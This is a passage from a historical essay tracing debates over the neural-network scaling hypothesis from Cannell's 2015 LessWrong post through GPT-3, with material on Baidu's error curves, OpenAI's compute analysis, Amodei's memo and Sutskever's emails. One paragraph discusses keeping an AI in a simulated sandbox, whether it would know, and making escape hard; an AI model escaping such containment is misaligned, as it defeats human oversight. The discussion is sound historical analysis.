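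On balance, Cannell believed that size mattered far more than most people on LessWrong thought, and that neural networks were the right thing to scale up. But he expected researchers to add a controller, a memory and a reward system modelled on the brain's, and he wrote in the comments that there was probably still a lot of research to do. His view is closer to the weak form of the scaling hypothesis than to the strong one.

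### Horses, parrots and face blindness

The most persistent critic in the comments, a user called V_V, thought Cannell had ignored the evidence for built-in modules. People use the same brain regions for the same tasks, and this is largely true across species too. Damage to one region can cause a specific disability, such as being unable to recognise faces. Many mammals can do complicated things almost from birth. V_V suspected that if the brain had a universal learner at all, it was an inefficient backup for when the specialised parts failed.

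Cannell had conceded in the post that the consistent layout seemed to favour modules. In the comments, he argued that the layout is consistent because the patch of cortex that gets input from the eyes becomes visual, and each function has a best location, given the need to keep wires short. V_V replied that the eyes are at the front of the head and the visual cortex is at the back. Cannell answered that the signals first go through a relay in the middle of the brain, so moving the visual cortex forward wouldn't help. His explanation predicts that rerouting the inputs will move the functions, as happened in the ferrets, so it can be tested even though it sounds as if it could fit almost any layout.

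Brain injuries were weaker evidence than V_V supposed, because damage to the part of the brain that stores a skill will destroy the skill whether it was learned or innate. V_V's better example was people born with a missing or malformed brain region. Other regions have all of childhood to take over its function, but they don't always do so. Cannell replied that brains reassign tasks all the time, and that this takes about as long as learning everything again. That is a reasonable explanation for a stroke patient's disability, but not for one that lasts from birth to old age.

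V_V pointed out that a newborn horse can walk and run within hours. Cannell attributed this to innate brainstem circuits, and argued that animals with small brains and short lives rely on such circuits because they have less to gain from learning. He granted that the brain was certainly not a pure universal learning machine. By this point the disagreement was mostly about degree, as a few readers said. One thought the ferret experiments had refuted only a "fundamentalist" version of modularity, and that the truth was probably a mixture of the two theories.

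In a separate LessWrong thread, another critic asked why parrots are better at language tasks than cats, whose brains are much larger. Cannell offered a bet that parrots have more neurons than cats in the parts of the brain that do general learning. He then found a conference abstract showing that parrots and songbirds pack neurons two to eight times as densely as primates do. The largest parrots had as many neurons in the relevant region as many monkeys have in their cortex. Even the smallest monkeys have about 400 million cortical neurons, while cats have about 300 million.

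The critic said this made a lot of sense, and it's the closest these debates came to a successful prediction from scale. But the critic then brought up chimpanzees, which have about six billion cortical neurons and don't seem to be better at language than parrots. Cannell replied that parrots probably have a longer period of childhood learning, and that nobody had tested enough chimpanzees. Both may be true, but the theory needed an extra factor to explain just a second animal, so it had not been tested very hard.

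Large language models learn grammar and translation with very little built in. This removes one reason for thinking that brains must have special circuits for such things, though it doesn't settle how the human brain works. The brain debate also mattered less for predicting AI than either side assumed. If the brain is a universal learner, that's a good reason to think a machine could be one. But a large general network might work even if the brain is full of specialized modules, because those could have evolved for reasons that don't apply to machines.

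### Did networks need special designs?

Cannell had said that deep learning works with a small set of hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training starts. The critic who brought up parrots replied that the best networks had quite a few, and that only a small number of researchers could tune them well enough to get record results. The critic added that nobody used the same network for both images and sound because it wouldn't work very well, and that evolution would presumably have tuned the brain's regions to their jobs for the same reason.

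This critic said that nobody expected to solve the remaining problems by "throwing yet larger deep learning networks at the problem", and that researchers would instead build more knowledge into the architecture. As evidence, the critic cited Geoffrey Hinton's wish to build three-dimensional geometry into vision networks. The critic also called IBM's Watson, the question-answering system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the best language system ever made, and argued that a single deep network with the same computing power would do worse. Watson used neural networks for some subtasks, but its overall design was nothing like a brain.

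This criticism is valuable evidence because it predates GPT-3 by years. The critic had a background in machine learning, knew the argument for scaling, and rejected it for technical reasons. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the critic privately agreed and was trying to keep the idea quiet.

Later evidence has weakened the objection. Researchers now use transformers for text, images and sound. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's exact shape hardly matters, and GPT-3 was essentially a bigger GPT-2. The critic was right that training a large network takes skill, but that skill carried over between tasks much better than the critic expected.

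Cannell's replies at the time were not very good. About Watson he wrote only that it was "Not an AGI", which was also true of every other AI system. He also said that he didn't believe deep learning in its current form was the grail of AI, and that network design had plenty of room for improvement. So he partly agreed with the critic, and was defending a much weaker claim than that bigger networks would be enough.

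Cannell challenged the critic to make specific predictions about neural networks for the next five years, and said he expected to "dominate" in any bets. The critic never named a test or a date, but predicted that progress would come from making vision networks better at vision and language networks better at language, and thought engineers would take this approach over the next five to ten years. GPT-3 came out about five years later and could translate, answer questions and do small sums without a special design for any of them. Cannell would have had a good case for winning a bet on the critic's prediction, although he hadn't named a test either.

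In another argument, under the 2015 post, a critic eventually changed position. The critic had said that no neural network could efficiently learn the parity function, which is whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of ones. Computing it for a long string takes many steps that depend on one another, and the critic saw no reason why more computing power would help, because "you can't fight exponentials that way". Another reader downloaded a neural network library and, after adjusting the settings many times, trained a tiny network to do it in a few minutes on a laptop. The experimenter admitted that this was hardly better than trying small programs at random.

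Shortly afterwards, the critic reported that DeepMind had just published a network that could solve the problem. The result made the critic more confident that neural networks were general, but it was a poor example of scaling. The critic had been right that computing power alone wouldn't solve the problem, since DeepMind had used a new arrangement of gates and shared weights between the layers.

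V_V also objected that networks needed too much data. Image networks required enormous labelled collections, and translation systems needed millions of sentence pairs and still performed worse than humans. V_V argued that people learn from far less, so they must start with more knowledge built in. Cannell replied that the Atari program had become roughly superhuman by its third day of training, whereas a human player arrives with years of practice at seeing and moving. V_V still looks right about the brain on this point, since GPT-3 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But the Internet had enough text for the method to work anyway.

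Readers also criticised the safety plan. One called it "wildly stupid" to trust an AI whose values came from training a black box, and wanted to see exactly what he was programming. Cannell said that a simulated brain would be much easier to inspect than a real one, and that developers could read its thoughts in the logs. The reader who had asked about GPUs also asked how anyone could tell from a neural network's logs whether it knew it was in a simulation. Cannell replied at length to the other questions in that comment but not to this one. He told someone else that it would be fine for an AI to suspect the truth, as long as escaping was hard enough to give people time to judge its character. That is a big retreat from his post, where he had written that "you have already failed" if the AI knows it is in a sandbox.

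### Arguments from hardware

Carl Shulman, a forum regular then at MIRI (still called the Singularity Institute), and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg set out the usual argument from hardware in their 2010 paper, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. Computers as powerful as a brain will become cheap within a few decades, the argument goes, and someone will probably write the AI software within another two decades or so. Shulman and Sandberg considered what would happen if the software took much longer. By the time it arrived, there would be so much cheap hardware that people could run huge numbers of copies, and the change would be more sudden.

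This argument is about hardware, but it rests on software being the hard part. It doesn't imply that anyone will get intelligence by enlarging a known algorithm, and it applies equally to hand-written programs, copies of human brains and neural networks. Cannell borrowed the idea when he wrote in 2015 that the world might already be entering a "hardware overhang", in which computers are powerful enough for general AI and only the software is missing. But he had a definite opinion about what the software would look like. He also thought that researchers soon found out what networks of a given size could do once they were able to build them.

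Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, answered questions about AI risk on LessWrong in June 2011. He gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, which were short timelines for that period. He expected the team that built such a machine to scale it up well beyond human level before it began to improve itself. But he said he was unsure how far this would go, and thought that even the best possible algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from extra computing power. The interview is therefore weak evidence that he believed the scaling hypothesis, although he did take AI seriously early.

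By 2015, people on LessWrong were wondering what had become of Legg. The reader who asked Cannell about GPUs also asked what Legg's plan was, since he was worried about existential risk yet was racing to build a brain-like AI. Cannell answered, "He hasn't blogged in years", and could offer only an old quotation suggesting that Legg thought human extinction was probably inevitable. Readers couldn't tell whether Legg had stopped writing because he was cautious, because he was busy, or because Google had bought his company in 2014.

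The bluntest statement of the scaling hypothesis under the 2015 post came from a commenter who offered a "more sinister interpretation" of it. The commenter suggested that a person might be a fairly simple network that repeats what was in its data. If so, people could make an AI that imitates human behaviour by training a "rather simple (but large) neural net" on recordings of humans, and would need only the hardware and the data. The commenter added that such an AI would be a black box with no explicit values, though it might behave ethically if the humans in its data did. This proposal is closer to GPT-3 than anything Cannell wrote in the post, and it took up a few lines in a very long comment section.

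Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, was more careful. In 2016 he proposed preparing for the possibility that known techniques would be enough to build artificial general intelligence, and he called this work prosaic AI alignment.

### Popular, then forgotten

LessWrong's readers received Cannell's 2015 post well. One called it the best case for near-term AI they had read, and another thought it was among the best posts on the site. When someone asked why a post with so many upvotes wasn't in Main, Cannell moved it there. At least one reader concluded that the brain was more of a universal learner than they had thought.

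The people Cannell most needed to persuade had less reason to trust him. The critic with the parrots admitted to not following his physics, and had a policy of not changing their mind because of forum posts on unfamiliar topics, where they had "no way to distinguish experts from crackpots". This was sensible, and it must have applied to many readers of his posts, which spent several thousand words on the basal ganglia. Cannell's manner didn't help. He told the critic to "Update, or provide counter evidence, or stop wasting my time", and another user objected to his rudeness.

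After the summer, people mostly stopped talking about the post. About sixty posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum link to it. Ten are from 2015, the next is from November 2018, and more than forty date from after GPT-3. LessWrong was unusually quiet in 2016 and 2017, which explains some of the gap, and links measure influence only roughly. Still, if the post had changed how the community thought about AI, someone would probably have cited it in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

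After GPT-4's release in 2023, Cannell claimed vindication in a LessWrong discussion. He wrote that the scaling hypothesis was "core" to his view, because new abilities emerge automatically once a universal learning architecture gets big enough. He said the best evidence for the hypothesis, "and thus my 2015 ULM post", was that AI systems began to match people when their training used about as much computation as a human brain. He judged GPT-4 at least as capable as the brain's language areas alone, but weak at planning and still lacking a few components that every intelligent brain has.

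He deserves a good deal of credit for saying publicly in 2015 that general learning algorithms on large networks would reach human-level AI, that the amount of computation mattered more than clever design, and that the training data would determine what sort of mind resulted. His critics denied most of this, and he was right on the main question about AI. But the 2023 summary simplifies his original post, in which he expected AIs to grow up in virtual worlds under the guidance of a reward system and dismissed the kind of learning that produced GPT-3. A reader who believed the whole post would have watched the Atari programs and could easily have ignored a language model.

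## How did forum opinion move between 2018 and GPT-3?

In 2015, Cannell had to base the case for large neural networks on evidence from ferrets, Atari games and rough arithmetic about GPUs. By the end of 2019, much better evidence was public: measured error curves from Baidu, OpenAI's figures on training compute, samples of GPT-2's writing, and an essay by a leading AI researcher on why computation beats cleverness. Forum readers discussed most of this at length. A few moved towards the scaling hypothesis, but many were impressed and still expected progress to stall for lack of money or ideas. Even GPT-3 changed few minds in the first weeks after its release.

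### Baidu's error curves

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues, all at the Chinese company Baidu, published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a study of how fast error falls as the training set grows. They used about 50 years of GPU time to test leading networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained each network on a small piece of its dataset, then on a piece twice as big, and so on, looking for the best model size at every step.

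Error followed a power law in all four fields. For models that predict the next word, the loss was proportional to D^(−0.0656), where D is the amount of text. Doubling the text cut the loss by 4.4%, and halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text. For images the exponent was −0.35, so halving the loss took only about seven times as much data. On these figures, language looked like the least promising of the four fields for scaling.

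The team also found that better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of language network had nearly the same exponent. A laboratory could therefore make progress by spending on data and hardware instead of waiting for what the paper calls "unreliable epiphany".

It would be unfair to expect readers to have predicted GPT-3 from the results of Hestness and colleagues. They concluded that language models would need far more data to improve much, and they hoped someone would find a way to make error fall faster as data grew. Their largest word-level experiments used 40% of a roughly billion-word dataset, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on nearly a thousand times as much. Hestness and colleagues also measured only the models' error, not their abilities.

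The paper seems to have had little influence on the forums at the time. Branwen mentions it in passing in his 2020 essay as an important early result. One forum writer later recalled knowing people who paid attention to the 2017 scaling laws and bet on them. If so, they may have kept their reasoning to themselves, but the writer was recalling this after the bet had succeeded.

### "AI and Compute"

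OpenAI's *AI and compute*, published on 16 May 2018, got much more attention. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, starts with the image network AlexNet at about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and ends with DeepMind's Go program at about 1,860, an increase of more than 300,000 times. Most of the growth came from researchers learning to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

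OpenAI was fairly cautious about what this meant. It warned that massive compute sometimes only exposes an algorithm's shortcomings, though in many areas more compute did seem to bring predictably better performance. An appendix to the analysis lists recent work that had needed very little compute, including the original transformer at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, when GPT-3 would use about 41,000 times as much.

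The next day, the forecasting group AI Impacts added the finding to its reference pages. Its entry, *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), gives the doubling time as 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI first published, and notes that the group had not verified the calculations. Two months later, in *Interpreting AI compute trends* on the group's blog, Carey (2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" and asked how long it could last.

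The argument that reached LessWrong was that the growth in training compute couldn't last long. *On AI and Compute*, a post from March 2019, reported Carey's point that the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the trend. Spending had to make up the difference, and the post estimated that even Google or Amazon could sustain this for only about two and a half more years. One forum user later remembered a blunter argument from 2018 to 2021, that the trend implied trillion-dollar training runs by 2025, so an AI winter was coming unless general AI arrived first.

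*On AI and Compute* also discussed an argument by Ben Garfinkel, who worked with Carey at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Suppose that capability equals compute times the quality of the algorithms. People already knew roughly what AI systems could do, so if those systems had used much more compute than anyone realised, the algorithms must be worse than people had thought, and adding more compute should help less. The post's author had first drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the graph, expecting powerful AI sooner. The author agreed that Garfinkel was probably right about the algorithms, but thought people might also have underrated what the systems could do.

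The post then estimated when a training run would use as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. If a brain performs 10^16 operations per second, it performs roughly 10^25 in 18 years, about a hundred times what AlphaGo Zero had used. The author expected laboratories that passed that point to be "left waiting on algorithmic advances". Only a footnote mentioned the possibility that current algorithms might be enough, given more compute, which the author considered a legitimate position but one that went completely against their intuitions. Nobody argued for it in the ten or so comments. One commenter trusted an informal sense of research progress more than any forecast based on compute alone.

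The doubters were right about the trend, but this didn't help them much in foreseeing GPT-3. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in May 2020 would have used about 550 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 used about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, or a thirtieth of the 18-year milestone. The big change was that OpenAI used a similar amount of compute on a language model to what DeepMind had used on a board game. People debating how fast the largest budget could grow were unlikely to consider that possibility.

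Other sceptics looked at results instead of budgets. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), an essay from the neighbouring community concerned with future suffering, pointed out that nothing comparable had followed AlphaGo's victory in more than two years. It argued that if human-level AI were close, there should be ground-breaking progress all the time. Its example was a system that could play many games well after training on just one. This was a sensible test, and GPT-2 began to show that kind of transfer between tasks a few months later.

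### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. GPT-2 only predicted text, but with the right prompt it could summarise an article or answer questions. OpenAI admitted that GPT-2's scores on such tasks were far below the best available, and suggested that more text and compute would help.

Scott Alexander responded within days with a Slate Star Codex essay, "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence". A machine learning researcher had written to him that GPT-2 was a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the Internet and served it back as slurry. Alexander thought this might be a fair description of people too. He was drawn to the theory that the brain mainly makes predictions, and was struck that GPT-2 had picked up skills nobody had programmed into it, just by learning to predict. He gave much less reason to believe that anyone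 could afford a big enough predictor.

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin, another writer in the community, looked for mistakes in GPT-2's samples. In the most famous sample, scientists discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns. She noted that the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and that the sample's explanation of their origin is circular, since it says they may descend from humans and unicorns. She argued that many people would not notice these errors. Her essay was about human inattention as well as AI, and a reader could take it as praise for GPT-2 or as a put-down.

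The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist is now best known as a sceptic about scaling, but he admired GPT-2. In a LessWrong post from around the start of 2020, he cited it as evidence against Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued for decades that ordinary neural networks can't handle the structure of language. GPT-2 plainly could handle much of it. But nostalgebraist gave much of the credit to the transformer, writing "You need the right architecture". A commenter gave an 80% chance that designs other than the transformer would match the best language models within three years, and nostalgebraist disagreed. About a year later he wrote that two OpenAI papers on scaling had made him think it much less likely that transformers were specially suited to language.

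Other readers of that post thought GPT-2 mattered much less. One complained that it could not tell whether its sentences were true, and quoted a line saying that a dog "has fewer legs than a gorilla". Another called it "not that interesting, sorry". A third thought critics like Marcus were being ridiculous, but saw "steeply diminishing returns" in the models of over ten billion parameters that big companies were training, and concluded, "Some problems don't get solved with just a very big transformer." That comment almost certainly predates GPT-3, since the commenter considered ten billion parameters absurdly large. These readers gave technical reasons for their doubts, and nothing they wrote suggests that they were hiding a belief in scaling.

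### "The Bitter Lesson"

On 13 March 2019, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, claimed in *The Bitter Lesson* that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research was that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He thought researchers kept making the mistake of building what people know about chess or speech into their programs because they planned as if they would always have the same amount of computing power. On that assumption, building in knowledge is the best way to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly more time than a typical project takes, a simpler method that uses much more of it pulls ahead.

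The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that every success so far had taken a lot of human ingenuity, and that Sutton was counting only the ingenuity his favoured methods saved, not the ingenuity still needed to design the networks and prepare the data.

On LessWrong, a reader replying to the link post for *The Bitter Lesson* objected that it makes no sense to talk about search without saying what space the program is searching. This is close to Brooks's complaint, since people usually choose the space. After GPT-3, in LessWrong's review of 2019 posts, another reader suggested that the essay might be the most important lesson of the 2010s, and admitted to having taken it seriously but not seriously enough.

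People could fully agree with Sutton's essay without expecting anything like GPT-3. Sutton recommended a direction for research, and he was as enthusiastic about search as about learning. He did not say that any existing method would reach general intelligence if someone made it bigger.

### Branwen's newsletter

In his annual newsletter, *2019 News*, Branwen wrote that "the theme of 2019 was scaling" and cited GPT-2, the StarCraft program AlphaStar and several others as proof. He noted that critics had said for years that size alone would stop working, but it kept working. It looked increasingly likely to him that "the strong connectionist thesis is correct", meaning that general AI would come from training a huge number of simple units for a long time on a wide variety of tasks. He saw no need for hand-built modules or a new kind of computer. His *January 2020 News* included more links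 about scaling.

This is the clearest endorsement of the strong form of the scaling hypothesis by a prominent forum writer before GPT-3. Branwen often revises old pages, so some of the wording may be later, but in July 2020 he was already pointing people to this newsletter as a place where he had made the argument. But he imagined a system that learned from many kinds of data at once and got its abilities "purely from the ultimate reward signals". Like Cannell, he expected models to learn from rewards much of what they ended up learning from next-word prediction.

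The passage also took up one paragraph of a newsletter that covered genetics, virtual reality and anime. Someone who read only LessWrong's front page could easily have missed it.

### "A disappointing paper"

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 without a blog post or a press campaign. Branwen complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that it had "sunk almost without a trace", apart from some snide dismissals. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalled that the consensus had been "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", the title of a post nostalgebraist wrote within days of the release. Branwen may have exaggerated how many people agreed with it, but he had already complained about the silence in 2020.

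The title was easy to misread, because nostalgebraist was disappointed by the paper, not the model. The paper tested GPT-3 mostly by showing it a few solved examples in a prompt and letting it continue. He compared this to finding a superintelligent alien and reporting only that it scores about 100 on an IQ test while blackout drunk and playing eight games of chess.

A year later, writing as nost (2021), he set out the full case in *larger language models may disappoint you*. He accepted most of the enthusiasts' argument, including the claim that a good enough predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. He doubted only that models would get smarter quickly enough along the way for this to matter soon. The abilities people care about might appear only with the last tiny reduction in loss, so a model could improve for decades without reaching them. The enthusiasts' only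 contrary evidence was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and he thought prompts were a terrible way to measure that. A mouse will show that it can solve a maze if there is food at the end, but GPT-3 was trained to continue text, including text by people who make mistakes. A wrong answer might therefore mean that it couldn't do the task or only that the prompt hadn't made the task clear.

His best example was BERT-Large, an older Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. On most tests, BERT-Large did about as well after training on the particular task as GPT-3 did from prompts. He argued that either GPT-3 was much more capable than its scores showed, or OpenAI had built a far larger network for almost no gain. He acknowledged that the comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-3, which often saw fewer examples.

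This was a good criticism of how people tested language models, but it also implied that GPT-3's scores were probably too low. His forecast was much weaker. He predicted that bigger models would be useful but "banal", and no smarter than GPT-2 in any fundamental way. He no longer fully endorsed the draft when he published it in November 2021, and later models have proved that prediction wrong.

### The summer of 2020

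Branwen first wrote about GPT-3 in his May 2020 newsletter, which he then expanded into *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He thought the standard tests had missed the most interesting part, because GPT-3's scores gave no reason to expect that it could invent new jokes or write a mostly working JavaScript tutorial, so he urged people to read its output. His writing affected at least one reader, a LessWrong user who reported that "AI anxiety" first appeared in their diary on 3 June, next to a link to the newsletter.

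Opinion moved faster once OpenAI began letting outsiders use GPT-3 that summer. In late July, the LessWrong user orthonormal published "Developmental Stages of GPTs". Orthonormal had been telling people for years that AI might be one or two breakthroughs away from transforming the world. After comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2, orthonormal thought that AI might need no more breakthroughs, and that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough. To orthonormal, each increase in size seemed to bring a new stage of development, a bit like a child's, and a moderate number of further stages might supply everything that was missing.

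In another post from the same week, "Are we in an AI overhang?", Andy Jones noted that GPT-3 had cost very little to train compared with the research budget of a company like Google. Jones worried that laboratories could already build something far more powerful but hadn't noticed, and that GPT-3 would prompt them to start projects a hundred times larger within months.

Opinion in the comments was still unsettled. One reader couldn't believe that Google, which had invented the transformer, had failed to see this, and suspected that it had large models it wasn't announcing. Branwen replied that Google's laboratories had no such models, because they didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis as OpenAI did. Someone else wasn't sure what Google would use GPT-3 for and thought it "a little early to focus on scaling up existing" models. Another reader answered that if making current models 10,000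 times bigger could lead to something close to general AI, it would be odd to spend the time looking for better designs. One person worried about the attention Branwen's comment was getting, because it was in effect a persuasive essay on why other companies should compete with OpenAI.

### Who had predicted it?

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen wrote that he had been "highly skeptical" of scaling's advocates when he first became interested in AI, between 2004 and 2010. Their argument had seemed like numerology to him, and nobody then had a general algorithm that could make use of more compute. He admitted, "I was wrong and they were right." The hypothesis had looked more plausible to him every year since 2010, but he did not claim to have foreseen GPT-3.

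In early 2020 he still thought the larger models that other companies had built after GPT-2 showed that returns from scale were starting to diminish. He expected GPT-3 to have closer to 100 billion parameters than 175 billion, and thought it might be hard to justify going much beyond that size. So the most prominent advocate of scaling on the forums believed it would eventually produce general intelligence, but suspected that the language models of the day had little room left to improve. He had also put a lot of hope in automated searches for better architectures, but in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he called that work a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model.

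Few people on the forums advocated the strong form outright before GPT-3. Branwen endorsed it in a newsletter, and Alexander came fairly close. Cannell's older case for it was still on LessWrong, but few people linked to it. Readers did pay attention to the evidence for scaling, except perhaps Baidu's paper. They argued over the compute trend and GPT-2 in detail, and many had specific reasons for thinking that larger networks would not be enough.

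In a LessWrong argument in late 2021, Branwen repeated that he knew of nobody who had made numerical predictions about GPT-3. Another user had posted a graph showing GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the existing trend in prediction error. Branwen asked for a link to anyone who had said in 2018 what a model with 1.5 billion parameters would be able to do, or that learning from a few examples would appear at around ten times that size. The other user said no, and added that people make very few specific predictions about such things. The same user had also not seen sceptics who trusted smooth trends predict that GPT-3's abilities were impossible or very unlikely, so GPT-3 could hardly prove them wrong.

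## What did OpenAI's researchers believe, and what did they keep private?

Before GPT-3, several people at OpenAI considered compute far more important than most forum readers did. They disagreed about why, and in 2017 and early 2018 the lab's leaders expected general AI to come from competitive games, not from text. OpenAI published much of its argument for compute. It held back evidence for scaling for about six months in the best-documented case, reportedly for competitive reasons.

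### Dario Amodei at Baidu and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, joined OpenAI in 2016. He led its safety team until 2018 and then led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had read some of Yudkowsky's early writing years before and thought AI looked far away. AlexNet's success in 2012 made him think AI was starting to work, so he left another field of science to join Andrew Ng's group at Baidu.

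Amodei's job there was to help build the best speech recognition system possible, with plenty of data and GPUs. He tried the simplest experiments he could think of: adding layers to the network, training it for longer, and giving it new data so that it repeated each example less often. The results followed very consistent patterns. Amodei called this beginner's luck, because a postdoc has to produce an idea that looks clever and new, while he only had to reduce errors. At first he assumed the patterns held only for speech.

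Shortly before OpenAI started, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, one of the creators of AlexNet and soon OpenAI's research director. Sutskever told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general, and that a network will learn if people give it good data and enough room and avoid numerical mistakes. He then saw the same pattern in Dota 2, a team video game that OpenAI was training programs to play, and in robotics. Many researchers considered robotics a counterexample because progress was slow, but Amodei thought the field only lacked data.

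GPT-1 convinced him about language. The model had learned only to predict text, but with a little extra training it could do tasks such as translation, which made it "halfway to everywhere".

This recollection comes from the head of a company whose business depends on scaling. The part about Baidu is easy to believe, because Baidu's 2017 study of error curves found smooth improvement in speech and three other fields. But that study can't show how much Amodei concluded from his own experiments at the time.

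### "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis"

Amodei set out his view for colleagues in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in February 2026 to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The memo's main claim was that clever new techniques matter very little and only a few things matter a lot. He thought he had listed seven:

1. Raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
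3. The quality of the data and how much ground it covers. A model trained on one kind of text may get better at that kind and little else.
4. How long training lasts.
5. An objective that can "scale to the moon", meaning a measure of success that keeps rewarding improvement however capable the model gets. Predicting the next word is one example. Reaching a goal in reinforcement learning is another.
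6. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. If each of 100 layers made its input 10% bigger, a signal would grow about 14,000-fold on its way through. If each made it 10% smaller, almost nothing would be left.
7. Conditioning, which is closely related. Training is badly conditioned when a small change to some parameters has a huge effect and the same change to others has almost none, so no single step size suits them all. (Amodei ran the last two together, and said their purpose was to let the compute flow smoothly.)

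The number of parameters isn't on the list, perhaps because it can be calculated from the other items. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute and the number of tokens together determine the size of the model.

Architecture is the more surprising omission, since only the last two items involve it. Amodei gave it more weight in the 2023 interview. He said that older networks would have improved along a different slope, and that some things are very hard to represent without the transformer's ability to look far back in a text. The transformer was itself a clever new technique in 2017, so the memo's claim applies best to someone who already has a transformer.

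The memo is close to the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, but it wasn't specifically about language models. Amodei also had robotics and game-playing in mind, and people at the time treated reasoning as a separate problem. As he describes it, the memo contained no prediction of what a model of a given size could do.

The best support for the third item came later. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on fiction, and Amodei recalled that getting better at fiction didn't help it much with other text. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, which amounted to a crude version of linear regression that nobody had taught it.

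Amodei was less sure than the memo's title suggests. He told Patel that when he saw scaling work in 2019, he put the chance that it would lead to extremely powerful AI at about 50%, which he thought was much higher than anyone else's estimate. In 2020, after GPT-3, he expected further scaling to help but wondered whether adding a lot of reinforcement learning would be more efficient. In the 2023 interview he said that, among other things, he had been surprised that plain scaling kept working.

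### When did he write it?

Amodei had still not published the memo when he gave the 2023 interview, and it doesn't seem to have come out since. His internal writing rarely leaks. In *Dario's big leak*, Heath (2026) could find only two occasions when one of Amodei's long messages to Anthropic's staff had leaked.

This makes the memo's date hard to check. In the 2026 interview, Amodei said that he had held the hypothesis since 2017 and that Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson" a couple of years after the memo. That essay appeared in March 2019, which fits a memo written in 2017. But Amodei also said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, only nine months before the essay.

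He may have meant that GPT-1 had just started working inside OpenAI. In the same interview he spoke of his colleague Alec Radford "doing GPT-1" in 2017, so the memo could date from late that year. Or he may have mixed together events from several years. His examples from "back in those days" include AlphaStar, which DeepMind first showed beating professionals in January 2019.

If Amodei wrote the memo in 2017, he wrote it before OpenAI's "AI and Compute" and probably before Baidu's error curves. By the summer of 2018 both were public, so a memo written then would have been a bold interpretation of evidence that any LessWrong reader could have looked up.

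### Sutskever's emails

The other main evidence, emails between Elon Musk and OpenAI's other founders, is better because it was written at the time. Musk later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit made many of the emails public. Some appeared in court filings, and OpenAI (2024) released others to defend itself. Each side chose emails that helped its case, so they are only a sample of what the founders wrote.

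The earliest relevant exchange began with an essay on Slate Star Codex in December 2015, days after OpenAI's launch, in which Scott Alexander argued that making powerful AI open to everyone could be dangerous. Someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk the link on 2 January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within the hour. He described the worry as a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes enormously more capable in a very short time. If that can happen, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware.

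Sutskever agreed, writing that as AI got closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He considered sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup."

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, two of its founders privately agreed that its openness was temporary. Sutskever wanted to end it eventually for safety, but keep it in the meantime to help with hiring. This reservation wasn't completely secret, since in March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker saying that in the long run it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

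At that stage Sutskever did not believe the scaling hypothesis. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas". He thought computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell. He considered big clusters worth having, but less important than talented people.

Work on Dota shifted the emphasis to large experiments. In June 2017 Sutskever wrote that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He explained that a university laboratory could until recently compete with Google, because a large cluster only let a company run more experiments at once, which was a small advantage. Now that hundreds of GPUs could work on a single experiment, a competitive laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware as before. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

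He went further in his email of 12 July 2017. He wrote that five years of progress had shown that neural networks "were right all along" and had only needed modern hardware. He wanted OpenAI to expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million, and to increase its spending exponentially every year. He saw reason to think general AI would ultimately take "less than $10B in hardware", a limit about 800 times the cost of the purchase he was asking for.

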